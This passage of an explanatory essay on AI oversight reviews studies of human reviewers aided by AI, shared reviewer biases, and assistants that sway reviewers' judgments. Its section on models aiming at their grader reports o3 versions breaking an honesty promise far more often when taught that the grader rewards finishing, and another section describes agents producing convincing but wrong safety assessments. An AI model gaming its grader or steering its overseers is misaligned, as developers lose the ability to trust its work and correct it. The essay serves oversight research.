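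It is also hard to measure ε, because that requires true answers to compare with the judge's, and debate is most useful for questions where nobody has them. A team of experts with plenty of time could check a sample, which would help if developers knew what collection to sample from and if the experts didn't share the judge's bias. The researchers also suggest raising ε until debate can no longer settle useful questions, then lowering it slightly. Developers would then know how much error they can allow for, but not how much there is.

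### What people do with AI help

In experiments, people with AI help often fail to catch the AI's mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be right, then saw an answer from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and it was in fact right 75 per cent of the time. They revised their estimates, spent about 20 minutes researching online, and revised them again. Half also had a list of AI-written questions to guide their research.

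The guidance made no significant difference. People answered 73 per cent of the questions correctly with it and 74 per cent without it. Both groups would have done about as well by accepting the AI's answer every time. In an earlier experiment by the same team, an AI model scored 75 per cent alone, people who could question it scored 69 per cent, and people who also read its arguments for both answers scored 73 per cent. The team cautions that stronger methods, such as longer debates, might work better.

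On average, the freelancers' research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues put this down to confirmation bias. Several freelancers wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the AI, which can be a good reason for one person to become more confident about one question. Suppose research exposes a wrong answer 30 per cent of the time and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who starts out 75 per cent confident and finds nothing should become 81 per cent confident. But when research exposes a wrong answer, her confidence in it should drop to zero, so her average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall to about 57 per cent.

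In the experiment it rose, so people were probably reading too much into what they found. But the AI was wrong on only 12 questions, and the easiest web pages to find on some of those may have been misleading. Everyone also saw the AI's answer before doing the research, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from seeing that answer.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues got better results in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) by choosing when to ask people and what to show them. People and an AI fact-checker judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time and individual people 75.1 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, while a majority vote among people was right 71.3 per cent. Letting people decide those 280 raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

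Jain and colleagues then tried nine kinds of help on the hard sentences. Only showing people the AI's search results and quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, made them significantly more accurate. This raised their accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict were right about 86 per cent of the time when the AI was right, but did worse than people with no help when it was wrong.

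Overall accuracy reached 91.3 per cent with majority votes from people who saw only the evidence. Practice may explain some of that improvement, because overall accuracy was 90.3 per cent when more experienced raters later judged the hard sentences without help. Showing these raters the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

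Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe actions by AI systems. They used the most common answer among three people as the human verdict. Some people saw three possible answers from the AI model Sonnet, in random order. Others worked with Gemini, which split each task into parts and filled in answers where its confidence was high.

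| Help | Tasks | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with help |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Three possible answers | All | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Three possible answers | Those Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Task split into parts | All | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Task split into parts | Those Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people with help did better on the tasks that the AI got right. But in every 1,000 tasks, people without help would correct about 127 of Sonnet's errors, compared with about 71 for people who saw its suggestions. Shi and colleagues didn't design the comparison to establish cause and effect, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. When tasks were split into parts, Gemini filled in 96 per cent of the parts on one set of questions, and people mostly reviewed its answers.

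If help has this effect, some of an amplified overseer's errors come from her assistant. She might start to favour long answers because the assistant does, and never notice. Her verdicts would then be biased, but developers could not infer from that bias what she endorses.

### Errors that reviewers share

Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote among judges as one protection against bias. Suppose three reviewers are each wrong 8 per cent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the majority will be wrong about 1.8 per cent of the time. If they all err on the same pairs of answers because they share a bias toward the first answer, the majority will still be wrong 8 per cent of the time, and their agreement will make the verdicts look more reliable than they are.

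Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that AI agents used to research whether the next, more capable AI is safe could produce convincing but wrong safety assessments without intending to deceive. Much of this research has no clear standard of success and involves judgments that people systematically get wrong, such as how far a result from one experiment applies elsewhere. Training agents on human approval will tend to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the rest. A reviewer who once caught half of an agent's mistakes might then catch none, despite being just as careful.

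Sound studies can also together lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten studies find that a system is safe, each has a 20 per cent chance of being mistaken, and one correct study would be enough to establish the conclusion. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are mistaken is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are mistaken is at least 5 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues expect many such connections between studies, because AI agents often share their training and human reviewers share their biases.

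They doubt that debate or splitting questions into parts will solve this, since some parts will still need difficult judgments and existing methods don't handle related errors well. They accept that splitting helps when the parts are easier to judge than the whole. Their argument is mainly about future systems, and they say many of the errors current models make are still fairly easy to catch.

People are also unlikely to keep a bias knowingly if everyone shares it. If all the reviewers like confident answers, and developers have trained the assistants on those reviewers' verdicts, nobody involved may ever think of this preference as a bias.

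### Models that aim at their grader

The reviewer's coin toss is less of a safeguard if a model is trying to please whoever grades it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work during training. Some copies were taught that the grader rewarded finishing a task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and others were taught the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and finishing the job.

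| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. The grader was a program and the researchers had planted the beliefs, so this experiment doesn't show a model exploiting a real reviewer's bias. But developers also train automated graders on human verdicts, and those graders can inherit the reviewers' biases. A model that merely imitates what reviewers have rewarded will pick up a bias only to the extent that it appears in their verdicts. A model that reasons about its grader might also act on a bias it had learned about elsewhere, such as in psychology papers.

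This affects the reviewer who keeps her bias to save effort. A model that controlled the order would win all 160 pairs whose outcome depends on order, instead of about half. She had a good reason to keep the bias under the old conditions, but she needs to check whether it still holds.

### When correction is cheap and advice is persuasive

Suppose an assistant can predict the reviewer's verdicts well enough to find the 160 pairs where her verdict depends on the order of the answers, and she can mark each as a tie in five seconds. Marking them all would take about 13 minutes. That is ten seconds for each wrong verdict corrected, down from at least 37 minutes. A reviewer who kept the bias to save effort no longer has that excuse, and one who can't stop favouring first answers can now keep the habit from deciding her verdicts. If either still leaves the bias in place, she may distrust the assistant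 or not be paying attention, but it is much more likely than before that she approves of the bias.

However, the assistant also has to tell her about the bias, and could describe it as a flaw or as a sign of experience. Stich and Nisbett thought that teachers could talk students into a fallacy as well as out of one, and an assistant may be able to do the same to thousands of reviewers. The invented figures below illustrate how much this could matter, assuming that half of all reviewers would approve of the bias if they thought it over carefully without help.

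| Situation | Approvers who keep the bias | Others who keep it | Share of keepers who approve |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correction takes 50 hours | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Correction takes minutes, and the assistant takes no side | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Correction takes minutes, and the assistant argues for keeping the bias | 98% | 80% | 55% |
| Correction takes minutes, and the assistant argues for correcting it | 30% | 2% | 94% |

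When the assistant argues for keeping the bias, a reviewer's decision to keep it reveals almost as little about whether she approves of it as it did when correction took 50 hours. When the assistant argues for correction, the few reviewers who still keep the bias almost certainly approve of it. Most correct it, but only 58 per cent of those who do would have disapproved of it without help, compared with 90 per cent when the assistant takes no side. When an assistant is persuasive, a reviewer's choice is therefore strong evidence of what she endorses only if she disagrees with the assistant.

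Persuasion will probably be the bigger effect unless developers design against it. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues, nobody tried to persuade people to accept the AI's mistakes, yet people with AI help were often worse at catching them. Jain and colleagues' results support showing evidence without a verdict. Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether it helps to ask people for their own judgment before showing them any advice. An assistant following both ideas would ask the reviewer whether order should matter, then show her the pairs without comment. Even then, it could influence her by showing only pairs in which her bias did no harm.

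Developers could measure the assistant's influence on reviewers by having it argue for correcting the bias with half of them, chosen at random, and against correcting it with the other half. If about the same share of reviewers keep the bias in both groups, their choices probably reflect their own views. If 80 per cent keep it in one group and 2 per cent in the other, most of them are following the assistant.

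*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human approval can be part of oversight only if someone audits it against independent measures of the oversight's quality. Developers can audit a reviewer's accuracy by planting errors and checking whether she catches them, but they have no answer key for whether she endorses her bias. The nearest substitute is to ask her again later, after the assistant has argued the other side, and see whether she gives the same answer.
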